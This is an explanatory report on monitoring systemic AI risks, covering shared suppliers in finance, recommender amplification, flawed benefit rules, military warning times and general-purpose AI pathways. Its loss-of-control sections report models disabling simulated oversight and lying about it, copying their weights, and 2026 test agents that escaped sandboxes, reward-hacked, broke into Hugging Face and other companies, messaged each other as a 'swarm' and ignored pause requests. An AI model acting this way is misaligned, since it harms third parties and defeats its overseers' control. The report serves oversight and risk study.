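| Ten suppliers, one each | 0.10 | 2 in 10 billion |
| One supplier for six companies, four others with one each | 0.40 | 1 in 100 |
| Two suppliers with five companies each | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One supplier for all ten | 1.00 | 1 in 100 |

The market with two equal suppliers is more concentrated than the one where a single supplier serves six companies, but it is a hundred times safer for the grid, because neither supplier alone can bring down six companies. A monitor therefore needs to know which companies depend on which supplier, and how many failures the wider system can absorb. It should also check what the suppliers depend on, because the risk could return to nearly 1% if both built their models on the same foundation model.

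A shared model from a large supplier may still make fewer errors in total than ten models built separately by small companies, because the supplier can afford better testing. The supplier can also correct a fault for everyone at once. Sharing is often worthwhile when each failure stays local, as with a tool that plans maintenance visits. It is much harder to defend when a simultaneous failure would do far more damage than ten separate ones.

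### What financial authorities can see so far

Financial authorities have probably done the most to measure this kind of dependence. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis, coordinates national financial authorities but cannot make rules that bind them. The FSB surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

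A large majority of the financial authorities collected data on how financial institutions use AI, but only a few collected data on whether AI makes institutions act alike. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Institutions also used different labels for the same arrangement. Some banks call a model they bought and modified "third-party" and others call it "internally developed", so a survey could easily undercount the banks that rely on one supplier.

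No direct measure of AI-driven correlation exists, such as data on how trading models interact. The FSB suggests indirect indicators, including:

- how many institutions use each popular pre-trained model, and the data behind it;
- how many critical AI services depend on one provider, or on closely connected ones;
- how many of the most important banks rely on outside AI for critical operations;
- how much models in key markets can decide without a person;
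- how the cost and performance of rival services compare, which indicates how easily a bank could switch.

The first three would show whether a market looks more like the first row of the table above or the second. Outages of a shared tool can also reveal hidden dependence on it. The FSB cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors rely on ChatGPT, although it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them trade in the same direction.

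In 2025 there was little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations had affected markets. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (draft, June 2026) also found little evidence that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading. Some firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. These findings are mildly reassuring, but few authorities were looking for correlations, and a shared weakness may not show until the market is under stress.

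An AI tool that helps one bank can be risky if every bank uses it. The FSB describes a regional bank whose models flagged over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The bank contacted the businesses early, and more than 80% of the borrowers flagged as at risk avoided default. But if every bank in the region used the same model and cut credit in response to its warnings, a struggling business could lose all its lenders in the same week, including any that would otherwise have kept it going. A monitor would have to examine how banks respond to the warnings as well as how accurate the model is.

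Authorities that the FSB interviewed in 2025 mostly preferred technology-neutral rules, which treat AI like any other tool. The flash crash supports this preference, because monitoring limited to AI would have missed the fund's program. But AI models can be harder to explain than that program's 9%-of-volume rule, and a supplier can change the model behind a service without properly telling its customers. It seems best to record every shared dependence, whatever the technology, and then examine those involving AI more closely.

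The FSB's concern grew during 2026. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026). Bailey's most immediate worry was cyberattacks using frontier AI, but reliance on a few suppliers makes both these attacks and accidental failures dangerous. In November, in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank also warned of heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

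The FSB finished its sound practices in October. In the final version, it asks firms to set clear triggers at which an AI system must stop and get a person's approval, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that safe adoption of AI will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027. But the June draft described the practices as a menu, not an international standard, so a bank that ignores them might face no consequences unless its national regulator adopts them.

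Human approval also has limits. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal, and the FSB considers it impractical for people to watch all of them in real time. An approval trigger protects a bank only if somebody foresaw which steps would be dangerous. The E-Mini pause, by contrast, worked automatically, whatever had caused the fall.

### How recommenders amplify harm

A recommender is a narrow system that chooses which posts or videos to show each user. In a typical design, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and the company decides how many points each reaction is worth. The posts with the most expected points appear first.

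Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A calm post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post accusing a minority of a crime has a 5% chance of each, so it scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 and appears first. If the company made a comment worth only 1 point, the calm post would appear first, with a score of 0.11 against 0.10. The model makes the same predictions in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from a human choice.

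The best-known case is Facebook in Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and a United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. The mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where Facebook was the internet for most users. The company said that year it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

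Most of the responsibility lies with people. Soldiers carried out the attacks, and governments had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. Members of the military wrote much of the propaganda themselves, using fake accounts. Facebook also chose to employ very few people who could read it, and Reuters reported that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing posts in early 2015.

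Some evidence does point to the recommender. Amnesty International cited an internal company document about a video of Wirathu, a monk known for preaching hatred of Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from the system automatically offering it to people after they watched something else. This is only one video, and the figure doesn't show how many viewers became violent or would have found the video anyway. It is still better evidence than the total number of hateful posts, because it separates what the system promoted from what people looked for.

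The recommender's effect in Romania is even harder to determine. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed well behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Romanian intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and payments to people who promoted him. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the run-off. TikTok denies favouring him over other candidates.

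A network of coordinated accounts might have caused the recommender to treat Georgescu's videos as popular. Voters who were tired of the main parties might also have liked the videos, in which case the recommender would have spread them without any manipulation. Both could be true. The second- and third-placed candidates were fewer than 3,000 votes apart, so even a small effect could have changed who reached the run-off. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many votes the videos changed.

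The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone. It also noted that it is hard to prove an online campaign changed the result. The best evidence would be TikTok's own records. The company could calculate what share of each candidate's views came from recommendations, then rerun the ranking without the suspicious accounts. The manipulation mattered if Georgescu's videos lost most of their views in the rerun, and probably didn't if they lost few, but this test would not show how many votes changed.

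### Europe's risk assessments for platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act already provides a way to monitor narrow AI, although lawmakers didn't describe it that way. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess the "systemic risks" of their services each year, including risks to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights. The assessment must cover how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. The companies must also assess major new features before launching them, reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

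The requirement to assess features in advance led to an early success. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and agreed in August to withdraw them from the EU permanently, without the Commission having to prove that the app had injured anyone.

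The yearly assessments have been less impressive. When companies published the first ones in late 2024, civil society groups complained that the assessments focused on what users posted and included too little on the companies' own design choices. The groups also found few figures that outsiders could check. The Commission has since challenged some of the companies' conclusions. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations affect users' wellbeing.

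Each company assesses itself and chooses its own auditor, which is an obvious weakness. The company has the data and understands its recommender best, so it should write the first draft of the assessment, but outsiders should be able to test it. The Act gives approved researchers a right to request data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An international monitor could ask for the same right, or use test accounts that follow a fixed set of interests and record what the platform shows them. Test accounts are cheap and need no permission, but they don't behave much like real people.

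The Act also didn't prevent the dispute in Romania. TikTok already had to assess risks to elections, but the Commission didn't open an investigation into how it had handled them until after the court's decision. A yearly assessment is too slow for a campaign that lasts a few weeks. During the campaign, a monitor would need daily figures on which candidates the recommender promotes.

The threshold of 45 million users is simple and hard to dispute, but it only works for Europe. Facebook had around 18 million users in Myanmar, well below 45 million but about a third of the population. An international monitor should therefore measure the share of each country's people who use a platform, and look more closely at countries with few alternative news sources and few moderators who speak the language.

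### One flawed rule for a whole population

A recommender treats each user differently. A benefits system can harm people by applying the same bad rule to all of them.

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud and often ordered them to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes, jobs or marriages. The government first estimated about 26,000 victims and has since recognised more than 30,000. A parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

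From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used an AI model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related breaches.

But the model only helped decide whom to check, and people made the rules that ruined families. Officials interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not account for a small part of the costs had to repay the entire year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Some of the worst cases began not with the model but with investigations of childminding agencies, in which officials assumed that about 80% of the parents were guilty.

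A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how the model and the rule combine:

total wrongful demands = people scored × share flagged × share of flagged people wrongly penalised × average demand

If a ministry scores 500,000 parents, flags 2% of them, wrongly penalises 30% of those flagged and demands €15,000 from each, the wrongful demands total €45 million (500,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × €15,000). A better model that halved the number of wrongly penalised parents would reduce this to €22.5 million. Keeping the same model but demanding only the €500 in dispute would reduce it to €1.5 million. In this example, changing the rule for how much to demand reduces the total far more than improving the model.

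Australia had a similar scandal without any machine learning. Its "Robodebt" scheme took people's yearly income, divided it evenly across the year, and demanded money back if the average didn't match what they had reported for each fortnight. Anyone with irregular work could appear to owe money. The government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between 2015 and 2019. A monitor that covered only AI would also have missed Robodebt, which hurt many more people than the Dutch affair.

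A model's overall accuracy can hide a much higher error rate for one group. Suppose that 450,000 innocent citizens and 50,000 innocent foreign residents apply to a ministry for a benefit. The ministry's model wrongly flags 1% of the citizens, which is 4,500 people, and 6% of the foreign residents, which is 3,000. The ministry could truthfully announce that it flags only 1.5% of innocent applicants, even though an innocent foreign resident is six times as likely to be flagged as an innocent citizen.

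To calculate these rates, the ministry has to know who was innocent, which is difficult if it investigates only the people the model flags. It will then find more fraud in whichever group it checks most, and a model trained on the results will flag that group even more. The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of all applicants. This is intrusive for the people chosen, but a few thousand checks could reveal a problem before the model has scored millions of people. Ministries could also publish how many people appeal and how many of them win. This is cheaper but less reliable, since people who don't speak the language may never appeal.

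National auditors can do most of this work. But an international monitor that had studied both Robodebt and the Dutch model could give other governments a short list of things to check before buying a similar system, starting with the size of the penalty and whether people can challenge it before they have to pay.

### Less time to decide in a crisis

A parent who receives a false demand has weeks to object, at least in principle, but an officer who receives a false missile warning might have only minutes. Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected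 from high clouds as launches.

The software was not AI in the modern sense, and the case doesn't prove that anyone would have fired missiles if Petrov had believed the warning. But it does show that a person can check what the sensors detected against background knowledge that the machine doesn't have. Petrov needed time to do that, and the main worry about AI in military command is that people may have less of it.

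The danger comes from competition. When one side uses AI to detect threats and plan attacks faster, the other fears losing its forces before it can respond. So it speeds up too, perhaps by letting machines make more decisions. Each side then has less time to check a warning or call the other. If one side's system makes a mistake, the other side may respond before anybody notices the error.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide how to respond to an attack. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive, analysts need 8 to confirm the launch, and an order to respond takes 7. That leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the analysis to 3 minutes, they have 15. Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly argue that this makes an accidental war less likely, but that depends on whether leaders use the extra 5 minutes to think or plan to respond 5 minutes sooner, and outsiders rarely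 know which.

More accurate warning systems could also make operators more likely to trust a false alarm. Suppose false alarms happen once every three years and a real attack happens once every thousand years. Only about one alarm in 334 is then real, and operators learn to doubt them. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, an operator may see only one in a career. About 97% of alarms are still false, but the operator has more reason to trust the machine. The tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking is called automation bias.

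The best evidence of this kind of failure comes from conventional weapons. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The batteries had classified both planes as enemy missiles, and the crew that fired at the British one had about a minute to decide. Patriot used fixed rules rather than machine learning, and unclear procedures and poor training also contributed to the accidents.

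The evidence about newer systems is less reliable. In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a machine-learning system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean up to about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and often spent only about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says analysts must check targets independently. If the report is accurate, the system let the military mark people very quickly, but commanders decided how long officers spent checking and how many civilian deaths to accept.

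Direct evidence about AI and nuclear escalation comes mostly from simulations. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. These were general-purpose models in a simple game, with no advisers and no real stakes. The result is a reason not to give such models authority over weapons, but it provides little evidence about a narrow system that classifies radar signals.

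The UN Panel's mandate excludes military uses, so other UN processes have to deal with them. By late 2026 there were three main ones:

- Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been working on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Their mandate ran up to the convention's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so one state can block a result.
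- The General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain also cover uses other than weapons, such as planning and decision support. A follow-up to the December 2024 resolution arranged informal discussions in Geneva during 2026.
- In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Several nuclear-armed states voted against it.

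None of these processes can inspect a command system. Outside the United Nations, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is useful, but a country could formally meet it by giving a person 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. An agreement would be stronger if it set a minimum time for checking, or required confirmation from a second, independent type of sensor, as Petrov wanted.

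A civilian monitor can't examine military systems, but it can gather relevant evidence elsewhere. Researchers can openly study pilots, doctors and control-room staff, who also have to decide quickly whether to trust a machine. If doctors with 20 seconds per scan miss most of an AI system's mistakes, military officers with 20 seconds per target probably don't catch any more of them.

### Which signals to collect

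| Mechanism | Signals | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Market concentration; which critical operators share a model, data source or cloud supplier; how many failures the system can absorb | Operators, suppliers and sector regulators |
| Amplification | Share of a country's people who use the platform; share of views that come from recommendations; moderators per language | Platforms, and researchers with test accounts |
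| Flawed decision rule | Number of people scored; error rates by group; size of the penalty; successful appeals | Ministries, auditors and courts |
| Compressed decision time | Time people have to check; how often they overrule the machine; whether a second source must confirm | Armed forces, which rarely share it |

Reach is the easiest signal to collect and should be recorded in every row. It helps a monitor decide where to look first, but a widely used system isn't necessarily dangerous. The monitor should probably record shared suppliers next, because a list of who uses which supplier would reveal most single points of failure. The list would also help attackers, so the monitor might publish only the totals and give the names to regulators.

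How often people overrule a machine is harder to interpret. If pharmacists accept 99.9% of a prescription checker's answers, the checker may be excellent or the pharmacists may have stopped reading them. A hospital could find out by planting known errors in an exercise with no real patients and counting how many the pharmacists catch. Armies and banks could run similar tests.

The time available for people to intervene is worth measuring for all of these systems, and it can be expressed as a margin:

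margin = time from the first clear sign to serious harm − time people need to notice, decide and act

In the flash crash, prices collapsed within minutes, too fast for anyone who had to call a meeting first. In the Dutch case, officials had several years to spare and wasted them. If harm develops faster than people can respond, the system needs an automatic pause, such as the five-second one in E-Mini trading. Otherwise, somebody needs the authority and a reason to intervene. Operators tend to underestimate how long they take to respond, so a monitor should ask for the results of timed drills.

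## General-purpose systems, alone and with specialised tools

A recommender or a benefits model does one job, so it has relatively few harm pathways. A general-purpose system has many more, because the same model can help a criminal attack a network, a student plan an experiment and a campaigner write to voters. Four of these pathways get most of the attention: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

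| Pathway | Seen in the world | Seen only in tests | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks, and AI agents have broken into real companies during safety tests | Very high scores on hacking tests | An AI-run attack that cuts off essential services for millions of people |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Developers have added safeguards as a precaution | Models match or beat experts on written laboratory problems | A novice who builds a working weapon because of AI |
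| Manipulation | Covert campaigns and fake recordings of politicians | Chatbots change people's stated opinions by several percentage points | A campaign that changes beliefs across a country |
| Loss of control | Agents went far beyond their tasks, and people stopped them | Models switched off simulated oversight | A system that people cannot stop |

### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to find a weakness in some software, use it to break in, reach a system that people depend on, and do damage there before the defenders react. The evidence is strongest on finding weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that in one contest, an AI system found 77% of the weaknesses the organisers had planted in real software.

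Models have improved a lot since then. CyberGym is a test in which an agent has to reproduce known weaknesses in real software. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year, according to the United Nations report. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser during 2025. With the help of new models, it fixed 423 in April 2026.

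The Firefox figure is good news for people who install the update, but nobody knows yet whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Both sides can use the same model to find the same flaw, but defenders must also write a fix and get everyone to install it. A water company that updates its computers once a month can stay exposed for weeks after the fix comes out.

Attackers already use these abilities. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that one group had used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. If staff time were the only limit, the same staff could carry out five to ten times as many intrusions. The true increase is probably smaller, since attackers also need targets worth attacking and ways to profit from them.

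The evidence is weakest for the step from a break-in to large-scale harm. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand money, rose by 87% in a year among industrial organisations. But Bengio and colleagues judged that AI played a limited part in the growth of such attacks, and that it was probably secondary to other causes. They could not tell whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because better detection also increases the number of recorded attacks.

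At the end of 2025 they also knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. That finding is out of date, because in the summer of 2026 agents broke into several companies with no person directing them, in incidents described below. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August the company had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

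### Help with biological or chemical weapons

Unlike a biological tool, a chatbot mainly provides knowledge. It can explain a procedure, suggest why an experiment failed, and adapt its advice to the person asking. For that advice to lead to harm, someone would have to turn it into a workable plan, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, and carry out a release.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model did better than 94% of experts on written problems about troubleshooting virology experiments. This matters because troubleshooting usually depends on tacit knowledge. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards, after tests that had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could help a novice make a weapon. The safeguards therefore reflect caution, and a monitor should not count them as evidence that the danger is real.

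Trials that measure uplift directly, by comparing participants who use an AI model with others who use only the internet, have given mixed results. Earlier trials found small effects or none, and most of the effects were not statistically significant. A more recent trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks chosen to resemble steps in acquiring a biological weapon.

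The earlier trials give little support to the idea of large uplift, as sceptics say, but they were too small to rule it out. If 5% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone and 10% could do it with AI, AI would double the success rate. With 50 people in each group, researchers would expect two or three successes in one group and five in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. They would need more than 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models in the earlier trials are also long out of date.

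Law and ethics limit these trials too, and publishing the results of a realistic one could create an information hazard. Governments classify much of the relevant data. Researchers have tested chemical weapons risks less than biological ones, so the lack of alarming results about chemical weapons is not very reassuring.

As with biological tools, the physical work is the step where AI is least clearly useful. Models can now give advice over live video, which might help with hands-on work, but few studies have measured how much it does. Existing evidence makes it fairly likely that a model without safeguards gives a novice more useful advice than a search engine does. There is much less evidence on how many more people could finish the job.

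### Large-scale manipulation

Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, rather than persuading them with honest arguments. Most experiments don't distinguish between the two. They ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them AI-written text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again.

Chatbots are quite persuasive in these experiments. In the largest one that Bengio and colleagues list, with 76,977 participants, conversations about policy moved people's agreement by about 12 percentage points. In another experiment, AI changed people's beliefs about trivia questions by 17 points, while human persuaders changed them by 9. AI has less of an advantage in written text. AI-written propaganda shifted opinions by 21 points, compared with 23 for real propaganda written by humans.

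Developers can make a model more persuasive on purpose. According to the United Nations report, further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% rise would turn a shift of 10 points into one of about 15. In a laboratory, a model that researchers optimised for persuasion moved voters who opposed a candidate by as much as 25 points. Between 15% and 40% of the claims such models made were probably misinformation, and the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. Small models that anyone can download can be about as persuasive after similar training.

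AI has had less visible effect in real campaigns. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes, or realistic AI-made fakes, of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case, automated calls used a copy of a head of state's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary election. But AI companies that investigated covert campaigns using their models found little sign that people widely shared the content. Only about 1% of the posts that social media platforms flag as misleading are labelled as AI-generated, though platforms may miss much of the AI-written text.

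The hard part of persuading voters with AI is getting an audience. Unlike participants in an experiment, who read what researchers give them, voters can scroll past a message or hear the other side an hour later. In an example with invented numbers, a covert campaign in a country of 10 million voters gets 50,000 people into a long conversation with its chatbot and changes the votes of 4% of them, or 2,000 people. A popular assistant that 5 million voters already use could change as many votes by influencing one user in 2,500.

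A monitor should therefore watch the most popular assistants at least as closely as it watches covert campaigns. The company that runs an assistant, or anyone who secretly tampers with it, already has an audience. Influence may also enter through the training data, without any campaign. The United Nations report cites a study of 37 countries in which language models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if state media had shaped the models' training text.

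There is little evidence for forecasts that AI will become much more persuasive. One study found that models gained about 1.8 points of persuasiveness for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a model with a hundred times the compute would gain fewer than four points. Tailoring messages to each person added about three points in some studies and almost nothing in others. Greater reliance on chatbots for advice might matter more than either, but nobody has measured it well.

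### Loss of control

People can lose control of an AI system only if it is able to undermine their control, tends to use that ability, and runs somewhere that gives it the chance. Bengio and colleagues call these three conditions capabilities, propensity and deployment environment. An agent that can move money and run code on a power company's computers has much more opportunity to undermine control than a model on a laptop with no internet connection, however capable that model is.

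Experts disagree about this pathway more than about the other three. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that people will notice the danger and stop it in time. The disagreement is mostly about future systems, so today's evidence cannot resolve it.

Laboratory experiments have produced early versions of the behaviour. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated oversight system and then gave false answers about what they had done. In another, a model copied what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights to a new server. Sceptics can fairly reply that the researchers built these situations to provoke such behaviour, and that the "at all costs" instruction practically invited it.

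Models can increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in ordinary use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Agents can also work alone for longer. One study cited in the United Nations report found that the length of software tasks they can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

In late 2025 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. The weakest of these abilities was persistence, which means continuing to run while people try to shut the system down. No public evidence shows a system doing that for long in the real world. But the other abilities look stronger than they did then because of events in 2026.

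### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running as agents, could attack software. The agents were supposed to stay inside sealed-off computer environments, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

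The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. They were looking for solutions to their test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a better score in a way that the designers did not intend. The agents did not gain from the attack. Most already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a further check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

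People missed several chances to step in. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious it was, and testing resumed. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, but OpenAI's security staff did not receive the alert that led them to the cause until July 19. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests, although it did so for much of its other work. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

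OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real and carried on.
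- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic searched. Anthropic counted every run in which a model *could* have got online, so this figure is not the risk per run with internet access. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

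Anthropic's explanation changed as well. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did until that evidence became unmistakable. The company now blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, which favoured whatever let them continue. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns.

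This correction took about six weeks, and Anthropic made it voluntarily. A monitor that had recorded the July explanation as final would have classified the incidents as equipment faults. A monitor should mark a company's first account of an incident as provisional and review that account later.

Other developers and testers had similar cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI reported that the institute also found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in another test. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, according to the news article *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity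 risks* (2026). These cases involve three developers, so one company's carelessness cannot fully explain them.

The incidents are still weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because every one happened while testers were asking a model to attack something, usually without the safeguards that protect the public version. When OpenAI recreated its test with the instructions and setup that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for two newer models. Problems have also appeared outside hacking tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in new ways that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to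 the model and later restored some of that access.

The incidents show that capability, propensity and opportunity can already coincide by accident, and OpenAI called its own case a "warning shot". None of them was loss of control in the full sense, because people stopped the agents without great difficulty once they knew what was happening.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on August 26. OpenAI also decided that staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity that triggered it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This time limit only helps once an alert arrives, which took eight days in July. The two-week pause shows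 that a leading developer can choose to stop some of its training for that long.

### Why a group of agents can be less safe than one

Anthropic's models worked alone, while OpenAI's agents found ways to leave each other messages, even though most were supposed to work separately. OpenAI's agents divided up the work and shared what they found, and some described themselves as a "swarm".

The messages also changed what individual agents did. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but their refusals did not protect Hugging Face because the rest carried on.

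Simply having more agents makes this more likely. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of doing something unacceptable, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, that chance is 63% for a thousand agents. If the agents can message each other, all of them may be able to use what one has found. Copies of the same model are not really independent, however, so they are also prone to correlated failure.

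Groups may also be less careful. People in a group often leave a problem to somebody else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The agent that continued after the go-ahead may have done something similar. The United Nations report lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion among the risks when several AI agents interact, but in late 2025 Bengio and colleagues found little empirical evidence about such interactions.

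Adding reviewers can make a system less safe. In a hypothetical case, a single agent checks for a fault 90% of the time and misses it the other 10%. If three agents do the job instead, and each checks only 40% of the time because the others are there, all three miss the fault 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the time.

One solution might be to make a single agent responsible for checking. In the example, if that agent went back to checking 90% of the time, the team's misses would fall to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 3.6%, even if the other two did not improve.

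Agents can also interfere with one another's work, and persuading one agent in a group to stop does not stop the others. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause.

Training may make such groups more likely to form. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised communication resulted from training in which it had let agents work together, and it found that severe cases became more common during one training run. For any large deployment, a monitor could ask how many agents run at once, whether they can exchange messages, and which agent or person is responsible for stopping the work.

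### When an agent picks up a specialised tool

So far, general-purpose systems have acted with ordinary software. They can also work with narrow AI, which makes it hard for a monitor to tell which kind of system it is looking at. Biology is the clearest case. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, covers the risks of combining general-purpose agents with specialised biological tools. The Forum is an industry group of leading AI developers.

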